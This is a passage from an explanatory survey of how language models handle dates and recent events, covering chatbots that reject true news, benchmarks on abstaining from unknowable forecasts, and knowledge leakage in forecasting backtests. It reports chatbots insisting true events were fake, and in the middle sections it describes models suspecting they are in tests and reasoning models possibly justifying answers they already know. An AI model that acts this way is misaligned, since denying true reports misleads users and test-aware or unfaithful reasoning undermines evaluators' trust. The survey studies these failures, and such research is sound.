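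In the most successful remedy, a program extracted that date from the question and discarded every version of the statutes that was not in force then. It then gave the model the relevant paragraphs, which it found either by comparing texts or by letting the model choose from the table of contents. The two methods did about equally well. In a smaller test, removing the date filter substantially reduced accuracy.

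Web search was less reliable, partly because it favours recent text, and some cases depended on an older version of the law. For example, a police officer who ordered a blood test for a driver in March 2017 needed a judge's approval, which the law stopped requiring that August. With web search, models scored 20 to 24 points lower out of 100 on cases from before late October 2014 than on later ones. The date filter can't help with a question about the law "now" unless someone supplies the present date.

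## Why do models reject true reports of recent events?

A user with newer information should be able to correct a chatbot's outdated answer. In several documented cases, though, users mentioned an event that happened after a chatbot's cutoff, and the chatbot called it false, fictional or part of a test. The best-known cases each come from one conversation or a few questions, so they show that such denials happen but not how often.

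### Denials in 2025 and 2026

In late May 2025, a Reddit user asked Google whether it was 2025. The AI Overview, a generated summary above Google's search results, gave the correct day and month but the wrong year, 2024. Android Authority reproduced the error on 28 May (*Don't Google "Is it 2025?"*, 2025). Searching "What year is it?" returned the correct year without a summary. Google had fixed the problem by 30 May but, according to Futurism, did not reveal the cause.

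On 17 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and it kept giving 2024 as the current year. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, but it replied that these were AI-generated fakes and described supposed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the search tool. With search on, the model confirmed the date and apologised.

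US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. A little before 9 am Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked four chatbots why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that WIRED used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the AI search service Perplexity. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity objected to "the premise of your question" and replied that Maduro was still president as of late 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini answered correctly.

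Three days later, in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, the philosopher Brian Earp (2026) described asking ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado, the 2025 laureate, had received the prize. ChatGPT replied that she had received the 2024 Sakharov Prize, a human-rights award from the European Parliament, but no Nobel. Earp then pasted in a sentence from the previous day's *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong" and recommended that the newspaper correct it.

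Similar complaints continued into the spring. On 22 April 2026, a blogger quoted in *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* told ChatGPT that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. Mamdani had taken office on 1 January, but ChatGPT maintained that the mayor was Eric Adams.

### Does search cure the problem?

Karpathy's conversation suggests that it does. On 5 January, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the earlier error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Chatbots don't search for every question because searching takes time and computing power, and companies don't disclose what triggers a search. Perplexity told WIRED that its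 system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation on it.

The correct answer on 5 January is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI already seemed to have patched this particular error when Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after WIRED's test. A patch for the Maduro error would not help with the next unexpected event.

Search failed to prevent a denial in another informal test. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked chatbots whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT drew on news reports of the capture but presented them as speculation and denied that it had happened. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the news.

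A model can find correct news and still doubt it. In February 2026, one user read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning summaries, which users can open, for four questions about current affairs. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model found reports naming Pete Hegseth, but their 2026 dates made it suspect satire or an alternate reality. It still gave the correct name. On a question about the vice president, it reasoned that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that it seemed to be in a test. It treated the correct date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further support for this idea.

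The user found that the model spent much time and text on the hypothetical but nearly always reached a reasonable answer. This reasoning can still cause errors. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered whether the user wanted predictions written as current news. A model that adopts that reading could report a scheduled event as if it had already happened.

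Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested search more systematically in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions about fast-changing facts from 48.6% to 70.1%, the best result of 13 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. To find the cause of the remaining errors, they reran each failed question with only the pages that contained the answer, then added the other pages the model had found. If the model succeeded with only the answer pages but failed once the others were added, the extra pages had misled it. Both models failed mainly at reasoning about conflicting pages they had already found, rather than at finding the right one.

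Many of the questions came from a collection whose writers revised them until leading models failed, so 70% understates how well search works on ordinary questions. A wrong answer also doesn't necessarily mean the model denied a recent event, since it can pick an outdated page.

### Why would a model deny a true report?

The simplest explanation is that the model assumes a date near its cutoff, so later events seem impossible. A forum post from April 2025, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, gives an example. When a user told the model that it was 3 April 2025, it reasoned that its "internal clock" showed April 2024, although it had no clock. It then considered that the user's statement might be a typo, a sincere mistake, a test, or the result of a wrongly set computer clock, but not that its own date might be wrong. Replies to the post pointed out that Google's developer site gave the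 model no tool for checking the date by default, while its consumer app provided the correct date.

But supplying the date does not always help. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a conversation in which the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. The model's reasoning still placed that date in the future, and it treated the user's factual newsletter as fiction and GPT-5's existence as doubtful. A model can evidently repeat a date without treating it as the present, just as it can state one year and use verb tenses that fit another.

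A wrong year doesn't explain every denial either. Perplexity's reply mentioned late 2025, so it was at most a few months behind. It mistakenly treated information from late 2025 as proof about January 2026. ChatGPT may have made a similar mistake with Earp's question if it placed its cutoff too late. The Sakharov Prize was also a plausible explanation for the user's supposed confusion.

A second explanation is that developers train models to resist false premises. Users do ask why something happened when it never did, and a model that always accepts the premise will invent reasons. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of when models should refuse, includes a question about who directed a film "after winning Best Picture", although the supplied text mentions no such award. The expected answer is still the director's name, so the test also penalises a model for objecting too readily. WIRED's and Earp's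 questions had the same form, and Perplexity's reply objected to the premise directly.

The evidence that such training causes denials is weak. None of these cases includes a comparison of a model before and after the training. ChatGPT also rejected Republic World's question, which asked whether Maduro had been captured without assuming that he had been, and the question "Is it 2025?" contained no false premise.

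The third explanation is that the model suspects it is being tested. Developers do test models in simulated settings, so the suspicion is sometimes correct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined what several models wrote while working on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Internet services such as GitHub were simulated, and most of the models considered this possibility in more than half of their runs. Even so, every model except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

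Those tasks did not involve denying news, so they show only that models often raise the possibility of a simulation. Gemini 3 seems to suspect one because it takes "2026" to be in the future and looks for a reason why someone would supply that date. If so, the first explanation is the underlying one. Visible reasoning is imperfect evidence for this, because, as *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) points out, a model's written explanation need not reflect how it reached its answer.

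### How often do models reject true reports in tests?

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, all after the cutoffs of the seven models they tested. They kept only claims that the models judged false when given no evidence, then supplied accurate evidence from the sources Wikipedia cites. The first column of the table shows how often each model still judged the claim false.

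The second column comes from a separate test on claims from fact-checking collections. It shows how often a model that had judged a claim correctly switched to the wrong verdict after reading false evidence.

| Model | Still rejected a true recent claim | Gave up a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
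| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 69% |

Llama 3 8B accepted almost every true report, but it was also the easiest to mislead, so a low rejection rate alone does not show good judgement. The rates in the first column apply only to claims that a model had already misjudged, not to recent news in general. The models also had to choose between true and false.

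Five of the seven models were harder to correct on claims they had called false in every run when given no evidence. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the evidence for 47% of those claims, compared with 68% of the claims on which its verdicts had varied.

Models accept reports much more often when asked a question about the events than when asked to judge whether the reports are true. Lai and Huang tested six models on 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' cutoffs. For each question, a language model had written several news-style passages, including one with the true answer and one with a false answer. The six models answered correctly 72–87% of the time when given the true passage, and repeated the false answer 72–94% of the time when given the false one. How often they accepted a passage depended heavily on what they had learned in training. GPT-5.1 repeated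 92% of the false answers about events after its cutoff but only 43% of those about earlier events.

In one version of the test, the prompt asked models to check whether the passage was trustworthy, then answer from it or decline, but this did not solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of repeating false answers fell from 72% to 61%, but its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 72% to 56%. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell by nine percentage points, and it repeated almost as many false answers as before. The passages named no sources, so a model that had missed the event had little basis for telling a true passage from a false one.

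A third test concerns academic references, where a wrong denial amounts to accusing an author of fabrication. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked models to identify invented references. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 as fabricated, and 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. Reminding models of their cutoff reduced these false alarms, mostly because the models declined to judge, which is reasonable when they can't look a paper up.

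Looking up references can make models reject more real papers. With access to a reference-checking tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 43% of the older real papers, up from 13% without it. Models tended to call a paper fabricated as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database covers only part of the literature and often adds recent papers late. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a paper only when several databases lack it or when its details contradict the record.

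### Do newer models do better?

The same study offers the best sign of progress. In May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12% of the real papers from 2024 and 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7%. Each rate was within a percentage point of the same model's rate for older papers. Eight of the other ten models flagged 60–89% of the recent papers.

The two Claude models had the latest cutoffs, so they may have seen more of the papers in training. A check of whether the models could name a paper's authors from its title suggested that this did not explain Opus 4.7's performance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also has a late cutoff, performed about as well as Sonnet. But a September rerun on the older papers gave false-alarm rates of 15–16% for both Claude models, a bigger change than the one between old and recent papers in May. Kim and colleagues call the result preliminary. The models tested by Sun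 and colleagues and by Lai and Huang all date from 2025 or earlier, so those results don't show how often current models reject true news.

### What should settle the question?

Some scepticism is right, because users describe events that never happened, whether by mistake, for fiction or to manipulate a model. People also fake pictures of real events. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to show that Google's AI tools had produced some widely shared pictures of the capture, although the capture itself was real. A picture from a user is therefore weak evidence that an event happened, but finding that the picture is fake does not show that the event was invented.

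Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a model's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

Suppose a model assigns a 5% probability to Machado having won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, given that the prize has been awarded. A user asks why she won, which is perhaps 20 times more likely if she did, so the probability rises to 51%. The user then pastes in a newspaper passage. Someone who made up her win could also have made up the passage, so it might only double the odds, which raises the probability to 68%. If the model then searches and finds two independent news reports, together perhaps 100 times more likely if she won, the probability exceeds 99%. Two websites that copied the same report would count for much less.

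Suppose the model is 99.9% sure that the committee has not announced the prize yet. It then starts with a 0.005% probability that Machado has already won, and the same evidence raises that to only 17%. If the model is completely sure, the probability stays at zero whatever the user shows it. This is close to what happened in Karpathy's conversation before the search.

If a trusted source, such as the developer's system prompt, gives a date and the model treats it as the present, the starting probability returns to 5%. For an unscheduled event such as Maduro's capture, knowing the date isn't enough to confirm that anything happened, so the starting probability is lower and the model needs stronger evidence. If the model cannot search, it should leave the report unconfirmed rather than calling it false.

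## Can models recognise an outcome that nobody can know yet?

A model that calls a true report false treats a settled question as open. The reverse mistake is to treat an open question as if its answer already existed. For example, a model asked in December 2026 who will win the 2028 presidential election makes this mistake if it names a winner as fact or searches for the result instead of polls.

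### Early tests and the word "will"

Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, paid online workers to write 3,437 questions without a definite answer. Of these, 659 are "future unknown" questions, such as which stock will perform best over the next ten years. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 1,032 unanswerable questions for a similar set called SelfAware. Of the 100 they sampled, 15 required imagining the future, such as the fastest form of transport in 2050.

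Both teams added answerable questions from the same three older collections of factual questions. A program counted a reply as uncertain if it resembled a stock phrase such as "It is difficult to predict". On 100 SelfAware questions, GPT-4 scored 75.5 out of 100 for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, while two volunteers averaged 84.9. These scores combine all types of unanswerable question, including philosophical ones, so they are weak evidence of how well models recognise unanswerable questions about the future.

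*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) later put the future questions from the first collection in a group called "answer unknown", separate from "stale" questions, which are about recent events that the training data may have missed. The leading models it tested did well on the "answer unknown" questions and struggled with every other group.

But a model can get that result by reacting to the wording. The published examples of future questions use "will", while the answerable questions ask about established facts, so a model that declines every question containing "will" would pass. Amayuelas and colleagues noticed a similar shortcut in their questions about hypothetical situations, which were the easiest to recognise because they use set phrases such as "what if". The examples in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) have the same weakness, with a known question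 about who the current US president is and a future one about which stock will do best in 2030.

The two 2023 collections also lack a matching set of unseen events. Their answerable questions are about facts recorded long before a model's cutoff, so a high score does not show that a model has the date right.

### Why the future tense is a poor guide

Tense indicates when an event happens relative to the speaker, not whether anyone can know the outcome. For example, US voters will elect a president on 7 November 2028, 1 January 2027 will be a Friday, and July will almost certainly be warmer than January in Madrid next year. A model is wrong to decline questions about such events on the grounds that "nobody can predict the future".

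The same mismatch occurs in the other direction, because people often use the wrong tense for an event when they don't know whether it has happened. The table shows four questions that someone might ask in December 2026.

| | "Will" | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Result on record | Who will win the 2026 World Cup? | Who won the 2026 World Cup? |
| Outcome open | Who will win the 2030 World Cup? | Who won the 2030 World Cup? |

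A model that relies on tense gets the top left and bottom right questions wrong. Older models probably made the top left error in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), which takes its questions from daily news. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B refused roughly 10–30% of the true-or-false questions, even though the answers had already appeared in the news and the prompt told models not to reply that they cannot predict the future. They refused less often when the researchers supplied more recent information.

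A model's uncertainty about the future should also depend on the subject. It should stay confident about facts that never change, even when the question asks about a distant year. The models that Dhingra and colleagues trained did this only partly.

The bottom right question comes from a newer benchmark. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) paired it with the question of where the last World Cup was held. The stored answer to that second question, Qatar, went out of date in July 2026. They tested nine models on questions about future events and unsolved problems, with and without a search tool. On average, the models correctly declined 65.0% of the unanswerable questions without search and 60.4% with it.

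One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for the whole drop. Its rate fell from 80.5% to 35.6%, while the other eight averaged 63.1% without search and 63.5% with it. Searching made little difference to whether most models recognised an unknown answer, but it roughly doubled the computation needed per correct reply in this group of questions.

### Answer, search or decline

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, made the choice between searching and declining part of the test. The prompt gives the model a date, the role of an analyst's assistant and a client's question, for example whether Bitcoin's price will be higher in 30 days. It offers a search tool and explains that the tool cannot return information about events that have not happened. The model then has to choose one of three actions:

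- answer now with its best "directional probabilistic call";
- search for more information first;
- tell the client that no tool or analysis can reliably settle the outcome.

In the main test, Aggarwal asked 12 models about 40 cases in which a share's price would either rise or not over the next ten trading days. Short-term price movements are close to a coin toss, and Aggarwal chose the cases so that half the prices rose and half did not. The outcomes stayed sealed until scoring, and all the dates came after the models' cutoffs.

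Aggarwal could balance the cases only because the prices were already on record. The outcomes had therefore happened by the time the test was run, though the model had not seen them. The prompt gave an earlier date, when they were still undecided, so the correct choice depends on the model accepting that date as the present.

Each case came in four versions. One had only the question, and another added the current price and an earlier price. A third showed a full panel of technical indicators, which traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes. The last showed the same kind of panel for a different asset.

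| What the model saw | Chose to answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

Models were about eight times as likely to answer when they were given the panel, even though it did not make the outcome predictable. A panel for the wrong asset had no such effect, so the models were not simply answering whenever they saw numbers.

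To test whether the models were using the information in the panels, Aggarwal ran a second experiment with fabricated panels, covering 24 combinations of an asset and a date. The models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel of four items and 37.6% with a full, accurate panel. When six indicators were replaced with the same asset's values from an earlier date, the models answered 38.3% of the time. When everything except the asset's name was false, they answered 36.8% of the time. Aggarwal sometimes describes the 24.5% as the rate without a panel, but those prompts included a few figures.

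The number of indicators mattered more than their accuracy. In a smaller test with seven models and 16 cryptocurrency cases, the share of answers rose from zero without indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. Yet the same models were nearly perfect on a question about a coin described as fair. They can recognise chance when told that an outcome is random, but a professional-looking display makes some of them stop acting on it.

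### How good were the answers?

After seeing a full panel, models gave answers with a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.008 to 0.056. Of the answers that favoured one outcome, only 35.6% favoured the correct one.

Anyone who reversed those calls would have been right 64.4% of the time, which is a strange result for a coin toss. The models mostly expected recent price trends to continue, and within a case they agreed with each other about 90% of the time. If prices happened to turn around in the chosen weeks, nearly all the models would have been wrong together. The 257 scored answers therefore provide much less evidence than 257 independent answers would. They show that the models had no useful foresight here, but not that models are reliably worse than chance at predicting prices.

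The models gave a mean probability of 49.1% that prices would rise, and prices rose in 50.6% of the scored cases. These averages are so close that comparing them alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Is 50% an honest answer?

Aggarwal counts any choice to answer as a commitment, whatever the stated probability. But 50% is the correct forecast for a fair coin, so that answer doesn't mislead a client about the odds. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count as commitments, the commitment rate with a full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%, so about six in seven of the answers were between 35% and 65%.

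The Brier score barely penalises such answers when the outcome is truly even. The average distance from 50% was 7.7 points with a full panel. A forecast of 57.7% for a fair coin has an expected score of

0.25 + 0.077² = 0.256.

This objection refutes the interpretation that the panels made models wildly overconfident, but it does not explain why the panels changed what the models did. The models could also have given an honest 50% when they saw the question alone, yet they almost never chose to give a forecast then. Their average distance from 50% rose by only 3 points, from 4.7 to 7.7, while the share of answers rose by 47.5 points. The prompt also asked for a directional call, and 50% has no direction, so declining was the more accurate of the available choices.

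In pilot runs, the effect disappeared when Aggarwal added wording such as "50 = coin flip" or an explicit option to call the outcome unknowable. So how often a model commits to an unknowable outcome depends partly on how easy the prompt makes it to say that the outcome is unknowable.

For many open outcomes, declining is the worse choice. Aggarwal also tested questions about rain ten days ahead, and their panels included a probability of rain from weather models, which have some skill at that range. If the panel gives a 24% chance of rain and that figure is accurate, repeating it has an expected Brier score of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.18, better than the 0.25 for saying 50%. Aggarwal's rule still counts repeating it as a mistake. The rain questions showed the largest increase of the three additional subjects, from 9.1% to 55.7%, but they had no recorded outcomes to check answers against. Aggarwal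 calls them the weakest part of the evidence.

### How often did models search?

The additional subjects were cryptocurrency prices, sports matches and rain. Each model got 24 unpredictable questions per subject. It also got matched questions that the panel did answer, such as whether a certain indicator was above 42.6. These guard against a model that passes by refusing everything. A simple measure of how well a model separates the two kinds is

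J = share of unpredictable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined.

A model's J is zero if it declines every question or answers every question. None of the 12 models declined an answerable question, and together they made one error in 859 answers. Each model's J is therefore the share of unpredictable questions it declined.

The table gives their choices on the unpredictable questions with the most data on display.

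| Model | Answered | Declined | Searched | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.1% | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.8% | 1.4% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.6% | 19.4% | 29.2% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 26.4% | 37.5% | 36.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.6% | 76.4% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4% | 55.6% | 25.0% | 0% |
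| Qwen3.7-plus | 16.7% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 52.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.1% | 87.5% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 52.8% | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

On average, the models answered 42.5% of the questions, declined 35.5% and chose to search on 15.3%. A model that searches for the result is treating chance as missing information, even though the prompt had just explained that the tool could not find future events. Counting only how often models commit to an answer hides this error. Claude Haiku 4.5 never committed, but it chose to search on a third of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 held back an answer 21 times and chose to search in 20 of those cases.

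Some of these searches may have been reasonable. News of an injured player or a newer weather forecast can improve a probability estimate without settling the outcome, and the prompt described the search option as gathering more information before answering. Searching would help much less with predicting next month's Bitcoin price.

The ranking should not be taken as a stable trait of each model. In the experiment with fabricated panels, Haiku answered 45.8% of the questions with a full, accurate panel and Opus only 12.5%, roughly the reverse of their positions here. The averages in that experiment also conceal large differences between models. Four models never answered and three nearly always did, whichever panel they were given. Most of the increase in answers between the short and full panels came from the three Claude models, which together went from 1.4% to 40.3%.

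### What changes when models classify the question first

In another version of the main test, the models had to classify whether a question's answer was knowable and then choose an action. With the full panel, they labelled 90% of the questions irreducible, meaning that no available information could settle them. After applying that label, they answered in only 4 of 910 cases, counting both the full panel and the question alone. The instruction to classify first cut how often they answered with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%, so the request to classify mattered more than the extra text.

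The models could therefore apply the right label but often didn't act on it unless told to apply it first. Other work has found similar gaps between what models state and what they do. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) tested betting, tool use and conversations with users, and found that even well-calibrated models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were sometimes less consistent than much smaller ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each containing one task that an agent should carry out and one that it should leave alone. The best model reached 59.5% accuracy on the pairs. On average, models were better at acting when they should (80.6%) than at holding back when they should (59.1%).

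But the 90% figure has the same weakness as the tests from 2023. In the matched sets for the three additional subjects, the word "will" appears in every unpredictable question and in no answerable one, so a rule that declines any question containing it would get a perfect J. Aggarwal checked for this shortcut only in small models trained for the purpose, so the 12 large models may have applied the label "irreducible" partly because of the wording.

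### Training a model on dice and coins

Aggarwal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small 3-billion-parameter model, on 540 invented cases. Most involved dice, coins, jars, timers and calendars, and none involved shares, cryptocurrencies or weather. Half of the unpredictable cases came with a panel of impressive but useless data. These cases were paired with others where the panel contained the answer, so the model had to learn to tell whether the data settled the question.

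On the original 40 share questions, the trained model never chose to answer, even with a full panel. With 40 cases per version, the true rate at which it answers could be as high as 8.8%. It had not fully learned to decline, because when the prompt showed two prices, it chose to search instead in 27 of the 40 cases. A second round of training, on pairs of better and worse replies, reduced that to one case.

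The training carried over to other subjects. In six independent runs, J ranged from 62 to 100 (out of 100) for cryptocurrencies, from 83 to 100 for sports and from 75 to 100 for rain. The training set included 24 sports questions, but when Aggarwal left them out of four more runs, J for sports still ranged from 83 to 100.

To test whether the model had merely learned to refuse any question about the future, Aggarwal wrote 240 new questions, varying tense and predictability separately. For example, an answerable question about the future is whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. An unanswerable question about the present could be what number is showing on a die that someone has just rolled and covered.

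| | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 72 | 48 |
| Unanswerable | 54 | 66 |

The trained model declined none of the 48 answerable future-tense questions and all 54 of the unanswerable present-tense ones, as did a separately trained copy. A model that refused by tense would have done the reverse. J was 97 within the present-tense questions and 100 within the future-tense ones. These results rule out tense, the simplest shortcut, but the model may have relied on words such as "fair", "hidden" or "covered", which appear in many of the unanswerable questions.

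The covered die's result already exists, and someone can lift the cover, so it is more like yesterday's coin toss than tomorrow's. Aggarwal classifies 39 of the 54 unanswerable present questions as missing knowledge and 15 as chance. The trained model learned to decline both. Searching was never the correct action in its training, even in prompts that offered a search tool. The model learned to recognise when a prompt does not settle a question, which is useful, but it had no reason to learn whether the answer exists elsewhere. If someone asked it who won the 2026 World Cup, it might decline when it should search.

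### Where the training fails

The training was sensitive to the format of the reply. An earlier version failed when the prompt offered both a search tool and a persuasive panel, a combination found in only 9.0% of its training examples. Raising the share to 25.5% and using more realistic panels fixed this failure. A more rigid format caused further failures.

When the prompt asked only for a decision and a probability, the main trained model gave no reasoning in any of its 288 replies. Its J fell to 54 for cryptocurrencies, 4 for sports and −8 for rain. Another run scored zero on all three topics, while a third still scored between 83 and 100. Most failures were pointless searches rather than answers. But one model, trained without the 24 sports questions, answered all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrencies and rain, giving probabilities that were on average 18.5 points away from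 50%.

Accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 89–99% under a more natural format to 46–78% under the rigid one. Across the seven versions trained on all 540 cases, stated confidence averaged 84.0%, but only 57.2% of answers were right. Aggarwal attributes part of this overconfidence to the training examples, which used only 90% and 10% as probabilities.

Aggarwal concludes that the training works when the format leaves the model room to reason. The prompt for the share questions, where the trained model never answered, does ask for one sentence of reasoning, but only after the decision. A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so that sentence cannot have guided the decision. The rigid prompt was also used with different questions, and Aggarwal acknowledges that the effects of format and subject are hard to separate.

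All these results come from one independent researcher, who has released the models' replies so that others can recompute the figures. The training used one small model, and most comparisons had only 24 to 40 cases each.

### A test that includes missed events

Search was never the best choice in Aggarwal's tests of large models either, because the panel answered one kind of question and nothing could answer the other. A model that never searches therefore loses nothing in these tests, even if it would also decline to look up a result published months ago. The tests show whether a model searches in vain, but not whether it can tell a missed event from an undecided one.

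Changing the present date given in the prompt would test that directly. Suppose the prompt asks whether Bitcoin's closing price is higher on 15 March 2026 than on 13 February 2026. If the present date is 13 February, the outcome is open, and a model should decline to answer or give a forecast near 50%. If it is 5 December, the price is on record, and a model with a January cutoff should search for it. The wording and data can stay the same in both versions, so a model couldn't choose the right response from the word "will" or an impressive panel of data.

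## Do forecasting tests measure foresight or missing knowledge?

The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future, wait, and score the answers, but that can take years. Many tests, like Aggarwal's on share prices, are therefore *retrospective*. In these tests, also called backtests, researchers ask about outcomes that they already know but that came after the model's cutoff. The results measure foresight only if the model doesn't know the outcomes too.

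### Why a missed event can stand in for a future one

A model without a search tool has no more access to a result published last month than to one due next month. For example, in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a cutoff of January 2025, whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. The model reasoned that about one country signed per month. It answered 67%, close to the 63% chance (1 − e^(−1)) of at least one signing in a given month if signings happen at random at that rate.

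June 2025 was over by the time the researchers scored this answer, and no country had signed. But the same reasoning would have made sense in May 2025, when the outcome was still open. We therefore can't tell from the 67% figure whether the model placed June in the past or in the future.

Knowing that an outcome is already settled can help a model guess it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if researchers can score the answer in 2025, it must be no. In one set of questions that had resolved by January 2024, at least 3.8% had this flaw. One of them asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved so early if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only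 questions for which researchers could have confirmed any possible answer by the test date.

Search tools cause more trouble because websites update old pages without changing their dates, so a search limited to pages from before a certain date can still return later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found such leaks with both Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters. Researchers can avoid this problem by using copies of web pages saved before the outcome.

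### Can a model pretend not to know?

Each new model has a later cutoff, which leaves fewer missed events to test it on. To compare several models, researchers need events from after the latest of their cutoffs. They could also use older events if models could ignore what they know when told to. Li and colleagues call this *simulated ignorance* and tested whether it works.

Nine models received up to 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest model cutoff, April 2024, and 276 resolved after the latest, January 2025. Some prompts told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If models could follow that instruction, they should do about equally well on both sets.

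The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models memorize their outcomes better.

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering did not solve the problem. Written reasoning made forecasts worse on older questions and better on newer ones when the models had no cutoff instruction, and changed little when they had one. GPT-4o checked the written reasoning for references to events after the pretended date and found none in about 98% of cases. People who checked a sample of 36 agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time. The forecasts were still too accurate for models that knew nothing after 2022.

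One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. In its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro described such ceasefires as rare and suggested 10–20% as a starting point, then answered 4%. It may have lowered the figure for good reasons, or because it had learned in training that there was no ceasefire. The quoted reasoning fits both explanations, so reading it is a poor way to detect leaked knowledge.

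Three of the nine models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. With the instruction, their Brier scores differed by 0.086 between the two sets, and those of the other six by 0.064. When the prompt also asked for written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards reasoning models both for correct answers and for reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so they learn to justify an answer they already know. The experiment does not test this explanation, and the larger gaps could also mean that the reasoning models remember more.

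### Were the newer questions harder?

The gap would mean less if the newer questions were harder to forecast. To check, Li and colleagues looked at the predictions Metaculus users made in the first two weeks after each question opened. The users' Brier scores were 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, so people found the two sets about equally hard. The models averaged 0.11 on the older set and 0.24 on the newer one.

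But the users made their forecasts soon after each question appeared, while the models were always told to forecast as if it were the start of 2023. The older questions were at most about 15 months from that date, and the newer ones were at least two years from it. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably do worse on the newer set, so leaked knowledge may not explain the whole remaining gap.

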